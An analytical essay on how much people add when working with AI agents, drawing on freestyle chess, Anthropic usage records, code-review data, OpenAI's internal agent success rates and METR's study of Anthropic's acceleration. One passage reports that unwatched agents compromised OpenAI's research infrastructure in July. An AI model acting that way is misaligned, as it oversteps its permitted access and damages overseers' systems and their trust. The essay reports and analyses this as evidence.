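Much of their advantage came from preparation. They knew how each engine misjudged certain positions, and Stephen had tried out the opening of that decisive game in hundreds of engine games. They were weakest in extremely complex positions, where they ran out of time to find the answer. A player known as Alkelele drew a similar lesson, "Know Thy Engine!", from a game of his own in 2007 (*Freestyle report + annotated games*).

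Engines also did well in early Freestyle chess tournaments. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* reports that the machines running Hydra, a specialised chess system, missed the quarter-finals in 2005, which their operators partly blamed on a version they had installed two days before. A team running Hydra won the second tournament. In the sixth, in June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first among 112 participants in the qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

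The results of individual tournaments depend on luck and hardware, so the quality of the moves is better evidence. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses the 2013 engine Stockfish 4 to compare 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines alone in the same years. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. Their average error was slightly larger than the engines', mainly because engines played very well in test matches with more thinking time. Measuring agreement with an engine also favours people who consult several engines and play the move most of them choose. So by about 2008 the teams' advantage already depended on the measure used.

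The 2014 Freestyle Battle, a chess tournament, had 30 participants, who could choose before each round to play as a centaur (a person working with an engine) or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of 29 rounds. Nickel directed the tournament and wanted the format to succeed, but his figures are detailed enough to check. In 96 games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59. That is 56 percent of the points, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance could almost explain the lead. The centaurs also played White, which moves first, more often. With White split evenly, they would have scored about 54 percent.

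Almost all of that lead came from games against engines on ordinary computers. One privately developed engine, running on machines with 16 and 20 processor cores, scored 15 points in 30 games against centaurs, or half the points. Centaurs scored 58 percent against the other engines. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) reports that Anson Williams and his team of helpers won the tournament, so the best teams could still finish ahead of every engine. But for most teams, the person by then contributed only about as much as a difference in hardware.

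Nickel also describes how a person could make things worse. In one game, Black had a winning queen check but chose a safer line because he trusted several engines that at first rated the check as a draw. His opponent, whose engine was analysing while he waited, saw the win within three and a half minutes. On a test machine, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first sign of it. Someone who let the right engine run a little longer would have won, so part of the skill was deciding when to stop the analysis. Engines playing alone also avoided the delays and mistakes of a person entering moves.

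These games suggest that people kept adding something to engines' play for a long time, since good teams still had a small edge over most engines sixteen years after the first León event. The games do not show when people stopped adding anything, because the record above ends in 2014 and engines have improved greatly since.

### From short decisions and games to long projects

In most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person and the AI both answered the same question and the person picked the final answer. Someone who works with an agent on a long project mainly sets the goal, looks at intermediate results and decides whether to continue. This is a division of labour, which came out better in the 2026 analysis. It is more like revising AI drafts, as the physicians did, than diagnosing a case, but nobody in those studies worked with an AI for days.

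The meta-analysis suggests a rough rule for long tasks. On a task several times longer than its horizon, an agent working alone will usually fail, while a person who knows the project will usually succeed. The person is then the stronger partner, and the 2024 data show a gain in such cases. On tasks well within the horizon, the AI may be the stronger partner, and human intervention is more likely to do harm. A longer horizon would move tasks from the first group into the second. The newer data make the expected gain in the first group doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who were much better than the agent still lost time by using it.

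The experiments on decisions also mostly ignore how much attention the person has to give, though on a long project the hours saved can outweigh a slightly worse result. Chess results leave out this effort too, because both sides have the same clock and a team that works to exhaustion gets the same credit as one that barely intervenes.

Chess also involves little of the direction a project needs. The rules fix the goal, the result is unambiguous, and an engine can test a move by searching its consequences. Players cannot take back a bad move, only limit the damage. People in freestyle chess still chose which lines to explore, which engine to believe and how long to think, and even those choices kept teams ahead of most engines for years.

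## Records of everyday use

In ordinary work, people choose what to give an agent, when to step in and when to give up, whereas in the experiments researchers decided which tasks people worked on and whether they could use AI. Companies that sell AI models can observe people's choices in millions of conversations, and Anthropic analyses its records in a series called the Economic Index. The January 2026 edition includes an observed horizon.

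*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) draws on a million conversations from Claude.ai, where people chat with Anthropic's models, and a million records from the API, which companies use to build those models into their own software. Both samples come from one week in November 2025. Most of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of about two hours on METR's test.

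| Measurement | Who chose the tasks | Help during the task | Who judged success | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test | METR | None | A program | About 2 hours |
| API records | Anthropic's business customers | None within a record | Claude | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai conversations | Users | Users can reply | Claude | About 19 hours |

Naam concluded from company records that published time horizons are far too long for real work. Anthropic's figures support the opposite conclusion, and the Claude.ai figure is roughly what someone who believes human assistance adds value would hope to see. But that figure depends on how Claude judged the conversations and how Appel and colleagues fitted a line to the results.

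### Claude as the judge

Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each transcript and estimated whether the task had succeeded and how long a competent professional would have taken without AI. Nobody timed the work or tested the results, and most of the work Sonnet 4.5 assessed was its own.

Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations whose users had sent feedback. For API records, they used internal and synthetic data. They dropped questions that Claude answered poorly, and found that its answers to a simple question about success matched human ratings better than its answers to a detailed one. They claim only that the answers are right in direction, and warn against treating any as exact.

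That is enough to show that success falls as tasks get longer, but measuring a time horizon also requires accurate estimates of how long the tasks take. If Claude overestimated human working time by a factor of two, the API's 3.5-hour horizon would be 1.75 hours, slightly less than METR's figure. Claude's estimates correlate with the real times of software tasks, but they would do so even if every estimate were double the real time.

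Success is also hard to judge from these records. A transcript may show that the user was pleased, but not whether the code still worked a week later. METR's reviewers found in August 2025 that even code that passed automatic tests was not ready to merge. Judging success leniently can lengthen the measured time horizon as much as using a better model.

### A line extended to 19 hours

Appel and colleagues matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, such as modifying software to correct errors. They averaged success and estimated human time for each task, then fitted a straight line to the averages.

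An average like this can hide how success changes with task length, which is what a horizon is supposed to describe. Suppose ten conversations fall under one O*NET task. Nine are half-hour jobs, of which Claude completes 75 percent, and one is a 30-hour job that it fails. The group then averages about three and a half hours with 68 percent success, although none of the jobs is near that length.

In the API records, success fell from around 60 percent on tasks under an hour to about 45 percent on tasks over five hours. The fitted line crosses 50 percent at 3.5 hours, within the range of the data. It falls only about three points per hour, so if Claude overrated its success by five points, the true crossing would be just under two hours. The crossing also depends on how tasks are weighted. Across all API records, the success rate was 49 percent and the average task would have taken a person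 1.7 hours, so a line that weighted every record equally would probably fall below 50 percent well before 3.5 hours.

On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly with task length that Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate to estimate when it would reach 50 percent. They put that point at 19 hours, about six times the length of the average task. The average conversation involved 3.1 hours of human work and succeeded 67 percent of the time, so a straight line between the two points falls by about one percentage point per hour. If success was overrated by five points, the line would reach 50 percent at about 14 hours.

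The choice of a straight line matters even more. METR's curve, with a slope of 1 and passing through the same average conversation, would cross 50 percent at about six hours. If it were instead fitted to both the average and its slow decline, it would cross at about 350 hours. These are my rough calculations, and the 350-hour figure is not believable, but the data alone do not favour 19 hours over it.

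A straight line through these points also gives a success rate of only about 70 percent for the shortest tasks, which agents almost always complete on METR's test. So most of the failures on Claude.ai seem to have little to do with task length. Plausible causes include vague requests, missing information, and a judge that marks good work as a failure.

### Splitting the work or choosing it

Appel and colleagues give two explanations for the long Claude.ai horizon. The first is that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct the course after each one, which is the argument for assisted value. The second is that users select tasks they expect Claude to do well and leave out those that would take too long to set up, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks.

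The records cannot separate the effect of users' corrections from the effect of their choice of tasks, because they contain only the tasks people brought and only what happened with the user present. Suppose conversations about eight-hour tasks succeed 60 percent of the time. Two different situations could produce the same records. Users may have brought ordinary eight-hour tasks, of which Claude alone would have completed 20 percent, and their corrections made up the difference. Or they may have picked unusually suitable tasks, of which Claude would have completed 60 percent without further input.

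Comparing Claude.ai with the API does not solve this. API customers choose tasks that suit automation, and 52 percent of their work is in computing and mathematics, against 36 percent on Claude.ai. Each API record is a single request and answer, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a person may have corrected Claude before the record began, or the work may have continued after it ended. But users cannot correct Claude within a single answer, so the gap between METR's two hours and the API's 3.5 hours probably has other causes, such as selection, lenient marking or inflated time estimates.

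A conversation may cover only part of a task. If someone divides a 30-hour project into fifteen conversations, the records show fifteen two-hour tasks. If the project fails because the pieces do not fit together, the records may still show fifteen successes.

Two experiments could separate the explanations. In the first, the same model would work alone from the opening request of each conversation, and the same judge would score its result and the original one. The gap would measure what the user's later messages added, though some of it would come from facts missing from the opening request, a problem that also affected the comparison by Shao and colleagues. In the second, people would list their tasks before deciding whether to use Claude, and a coin flip would decide which tasks Claude got. If Claude did worse on those than on the tasks people normally bring, the difference would come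 from how people choose which tasks to bring. The second experiment would be hard to run, because people may hold back the tasks they most want Claude for, as some did in METR's 2026 trial.

The Index also estimates how much time users save, which matters more to them than the horizon does. Claude estimated that the average Claude.ai task would take 3.1 hours by hand and about 15 minutes with AI, a twelvefold speed-up. If users have to do the failed third of the tasks by hand, the average time with AI rises to 77 minutes and the speed-up falls to 2.4 times. Appel and colleagues similarly correct their forecast of how much AI could add to annual US productivity growth, lowering it from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using success rates from Claude.ai, or to 1.0 using those from the API.

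### Whether experience helps

In its summary of the January edition, Anthropic (2026) promised to track the 50 percent point in later reports. The March edition, which analyses conversations from February (Anthropic, 2026), gives no new figure for it. Anthropic did find that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was three points among people doing the same kind of task, and four after also controlling for model, country and type of use. Longer-standing users were also more likely to work through a task in several rounds and less likely to delegate it entirely.

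People may learn to direct Claude better with practice, but Anthropic notes that those who got little out of it may have quit. For example, if half of new users succeed 75 percent of the time and the other half 55 percent, the average is 65 percent. If two thirds of the second group leave within six months, the average among those who remain rises to 70 percent, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing people on the same kind of task does not remove this effect. Here too, Claude judged success.

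Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20 percent of those about how to do the work. So people were still giving most of the direction, although the study does not test whether Claude would have made worse choices.

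Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the subject, from novice to expert. It counted a session as a verified success if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
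| Troubled session abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value and month. The second row fits the claim that people help agents recover from errors. The third is harder to interpret, because giving up may have been the right decision in some of those sessions. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34 percent of the time, and people in other occupations did so 29 percent of the time.

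The ratings may be partly circular, because one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. The same person might therefore look more expert in a session that happened to have few misunderstandings than in one with many.

### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how long people let Claude Code run in a single turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

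Anthropic compares these durations with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, since a turn is measured in the agent's time and METR's horizon in human working time. If an agent works eight times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers more than five hours of human work, so the longest turns may already be about as long as the horizon. The median turn would cover six minutes of human work. With a five-hour horizon, the rule of checking every 1.44 horizons would mean one check every 54 minutes of agent time.

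Most people check far more often than that, but they are not necessarily too cautious. Many turns are short because the request was small. Checking 45 seconds of work may also take only a few seconds, which makes frequent checks more worthwhile.

As users gained experience, they approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to about 9 percent among experienced users. At a typical four turns per session, that is an increase from roughly one interruption every five sessions to one every three.

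Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more corrections. It also acknowledges that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people adjusting their settings. Approval may not have been much of a check anyway. Users approve 97 percent of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an announcement promoting a mode with fewer requests. Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but users who approve nearly all of them may not be reading each one.

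Users' reasons for interrupting Claude fit the argument about what human judgment contributes. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough to continue alone. Only 5 percent changed the requirements, so users seem to interrupt mostly to recover from errors or stop the work, and to give direction mainly through instructions between turns. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, which do not cover every case.

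Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of such stops). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* found that users intervened more often than the agent asked, but it also counted users who pushed back without interrupting. Neither result shows whether Claude asked at the right moments.

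In the API records, a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic says approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both rates are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none.

At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, better-written requests or changes in the product could each have caused both trends, so the figures don't establish that agents can succeed without frequent help.

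### Review as a limit

If one person steps in less often, somebody else may have to inspect the result later. Software companies usually do this through pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that tried to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Its chief technology officer set the target in June 2025, with a twelve-month deadline and no cap on spending for AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

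| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer, per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

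Output per developer rose 2.09 times. Some of that would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared how output changed for developers who adopted the tools and for coworkers whose use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is a 46 percent gain, most of which came with accumulated use. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 to 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. The gain was 44 percent in code projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones, which fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects.

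Pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Reviewers responded by reading less closely. The median reviewer kept leaving written comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Based on the table, the number of pull requests that got a written human comment grew about 1.7 times, hardly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

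This company therefore seems to have been limited by how much careful review each person could do. AI-written pull requests that got a human review took about 20 percent longer to merge than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. In Kwa's terms, the company moved from reading everything the AI writes towards accepting some risk of bugs.

Other projects show a similar pattern, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The review rate for contributors classed as fleet operators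 fell below 30 percent, but the same group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the remaining pull requests. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the 239 respondents said that AI had increased the number of pull requests to review, and that low-effort submissions by newcomers added to the pressure. Time for review is also limited outside programming. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that non-technical staff there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

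Code quality did not visibly decline with less human review at the company studied by He and colleagues. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. If quality did hold up, much of the earlier human review may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well. Either explanation would weaken the second premise of the argument, at least for routine code.

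But a team usually undoes a change only when somebody notices that it is broken. These measures miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain later, and He and colleagues do not rule out that problem. Developers also opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Without the company's records of reported bugs, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced.

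## Records of research work inside AI companies

He and colleagues could count the code a company merged, but not how often an agent had finished a task without help. OpenAI has tried to measure that among its own researchers, and published its results in September and November 2026. Its staff use new models before anyone outside does, so their records may give an early sign of whether agents need people less. But OpenAI does the counting itself and sells the agents, so it has an interest in the results.

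### How OpenAI counts success

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to look for evidence of how the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents had turned out, and to judge the results. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

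Fewer than half of those successes were therefore autonomous. The agents might have achieved some of the others without help, since people also interrupt to add a preference or speed up the work. So the interventions may have more than doubled the number of successes or barely changed it. OpenAI interprets its data as showing that agents need a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

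OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which may greatly affect the success rate. If 35 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35 to 65 percent. The uncertain tasks probably differ from the rest. People can soon tell whether a bug fix worked, but they may have no evidence for months on whether a suggestion about which experiment to run next was good. OpenAI's figures may therefore lean towards easily checked work, as benchmarks do.

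In these figures, "researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of the "research tasks" are ordinary software work.

### The rise from March to October

OpenAI's November report gives success rates for agents working on their own. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

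The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Rows marked "all" are broad categories, measured from August to October.

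| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (all) | 69% |
| Analysis (all) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (all) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Agents did best at watching and explaining, where a mistake usually changes nothing until a person acts on it. They did worst when their output had to work within a large system. The 29 percent for building environments is consistent with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its models designed were useful, though the two tests measured different things.

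Some of the rise since March may come from a change in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warned. For example, if agents succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of everything else, increasing monitoring from 10 to 30 percent of delegated tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30 to 41 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September data make such a shift plausible, since they show notable growth in its agents' output for monitoring and technical help, the two activities at the top of the table.

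But researchers also gave agents longer, higher-level tasks during the year, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving October's agents the requests researchers made in March.

### More agents for each researcher

If the rise is real, people have to help with a smaller share of tasks. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents did not complete alone fell from 77 percent in March to 54 percent in October. But if the number of such tasks grew by more than 43 percent in that time, researchers had more failures to deal with in October.

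Agent use probably grew by much more. The Russian article reports that each researcher at first ran agents for the equivalent of half an eight-hour workday per day, and by October for 5.7 workdays per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) dates the lower figure to May. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

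Those 5.7 workdays are about 46 hours of agent activity a day. A researcher who supervised agents for a whole eight-hour day could spend about ten minutes on each hour of activity. Researchers have other work too, so they must be leaving much of the activity unwatched or checking only the results.

In July, OpenAI discovered that unwatched agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that its training relied on and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff recorded 77 percent more workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of new hires, and the growth sped up after the July incident. Per-task success rates do not include any of this human work.

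At least one human job, helping colleagues with technical problems, did shrink. OpenAI's researchers now post less in the internal channel where they used to ask other teams for technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Together with the 72 percent success rate on technical questions, this suggests that agents have replaced some of the help colleagues used to give. Researchers can usually check an answer to a technical question immediately by trying it.

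### What researchers still decide

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in OpenAI's September data. This fits the claim that people supply the direction, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. A decision to abandon an experiment can take one sentence, while the code for the next experiment can take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share even if agents did all of it.

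Interviews with the people who built OpenAI's recent models provide better evidence. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas in September's GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the November report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

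In the pretraining examples, the person and the agent worked out ideas together, so a record of the agent's autonomous successes would miss its contribution. It is also hard to tell afterwards who had an idea, and people may tend to remember it as their own.

Researchers also thought that agents lacked research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Some said that agents produce "AI slop", low-quality output that someone has to review closely before using it at a larger scale. TechRadar reports that agents have weaknesses in planning experiments and in code quality, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. For someone running sixteen agents, these mistakes are more dangerous than obvious failures because they are easier to miss.

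One pretraining researcher believed he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. The data so far don't settle the question, because they mainly show which planning tasks researchers hand over, and a person who trusts their own judgment may never ask for the agent's. To test the second premise of the argument, that people are comparatively good at setting direction, OpenAI could have agents and researchers separately choose which of several experiments to fund, then run all of them.

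### Naam's comparison with METR's test

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* bases its case against METR's chart on two figures. At OpenAI, agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. Naam raised this figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. At Google, the limit is about nine minutes, according to a chart Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. That chart covers only one period, so it shows no trend.

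He compares these task lengths with estimated time horizons for models of similar strength. He bases the estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, each five-point increase on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. This gives estimated horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real task lengths.

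METR did not measure either of those horizons, so the gap is partly based on extrapolating a trend. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Using that horizon instead, the gap is a factor of about 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. This comparison is also imperfect, because Mythos is an older model from another company.

The comparison also depends on whose working time is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe someone who knows the code well, a 16-minute task there could take METR's newcomers up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, which would shrink the gap from 33 times to about three. If the estimates describe any competent programmer, this correction does not apply.

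### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trends predict. He notes that under exponential growth, even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at METR's recent pace.

The choice of an 80 percent success rate makes a big difference here. A curve of METR's form can be drawn through OpenAI's two published success rates for each month, with each rate placed in the middle of its range of task lengths:

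| Month | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March | About 50 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October | About 2 hours 10 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough. The 80 percent values lie far below the shortest tasks used to draw the curve, though the October value happens to match Naam's adjusted figure. The 50 percent values are closer to the data and suggest that the observed horizon grew about 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is not much slower than the doubling time of about four months on METR's tests. The 80 percent value barely changed over the same period.

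The two trends differ because the curve became flatter as agents improved on long tasks but kept failing a persistent share of short ones. METR found a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, whose occasional failures on easy tasks halved its 80 percent horizon. At a company, vague requests and broken tools would also cause agents to fail some easy tasks.

The 80 percent figure matters most to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking it, because someone who checks the work can use an agent that fails more often. In the simple model of an eight-hour task with reliable 15-minute checks, the person did best by giving the agent stages it completed only 37 percent of the time. The 50 percent figure is therefore closer to what matters when a person checks the work, and it also leaves a smaller gap. Two hours is about an eighth of the 16 hours beyond which METR could not reliably measure.

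### Whether Naam's series includes human help

If OpenAI's success rates counted tasks that people had helped to complete, the real horizon for autonomous work would be even shorter than Naam's figure. OpenAI's September results included such tasks and showed the rate of intervention separately. The November figures, which Naam describes as an update with a changed method, cover only agents working alone, so a series based on them can be compared with METR's test in this respect.

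The comparison is still not quite even. In METR's test, the agent can make a mistake in the second hour and correct it in the third. At OpenAI, a researcher who sees the mistake may step in at once, and the task no longer counts as an autonomous success, even though the agent might have recovered. Closer supervision therefore gives agents fewer chances to show that they can recover alone. On the other hand, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, as Claude.ai users do.

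Combining the two reports gives a rough idea of how much success Naam's figures leave out. In March, agents completed 13 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. If people intervened in more than half of all successes on such tasks, as OpenAI found for the months around then, agents would have completed more than another 13 percent with help, for a total above 26 percent. This is a guess, because the methods differ and the periods don't match exactly.

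Naam makes a good case against using METR's chart to predict how long a researcher can leave an agent alone. But his figures do not show that the agent is of little use to that researcher, because an assisted success counts the same as a complete failure in them.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Another way to measure what agents contribute is to see whether the company using them progresses faster. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Anthropic invited the investigation while it was preparing to go public. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

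According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes METR's report at length, the investigators received benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures, records of code and spending on agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. They also interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

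METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

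METR's estimate depends on unreleased models. It is higher than the 1.7-times acceleration given in a document Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the overall improvement.

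### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but was very uncertain about this estimate. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

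Naam thinks much of the acceleration visible in public models came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals do not make the whole company equally faster. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research showing that people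 struggle to answer such questions accurately.

A twelvefold speedup on some tasks is compatible with METR's estimate. If AI made 45 percent of a company's work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would be about 1.7 times as fast, because the unchanged part limits the overall speedup (Amdahl's law).

Readers outside METR can check little of this. Anthropic could remove anything from METR's report of about 100 pages, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about parts of the assessment.

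METR's findings about people are less precise than its estimate of the acceleration. Staff said that AI mostly assists researchers, and McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is evidence that AI added a lot of value by assisting people when it still rarely succeeded at the most valuable work alone. The third premise would also need evidence of how many hours people spent directing AI and checking its work, which these findings do not provide.

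### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also publishes its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude does this work under human supervision, so a project that Claude leads does not count as an autonomous success under METR's definition. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, as it did to judge success in the Economic Index.

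The other 74 percent includes work in which Claude may do most of the typing while a person decides what to do. The index therefore measures who directs the work more than who produces the output, and it suggests that people still directed most of the research in August.

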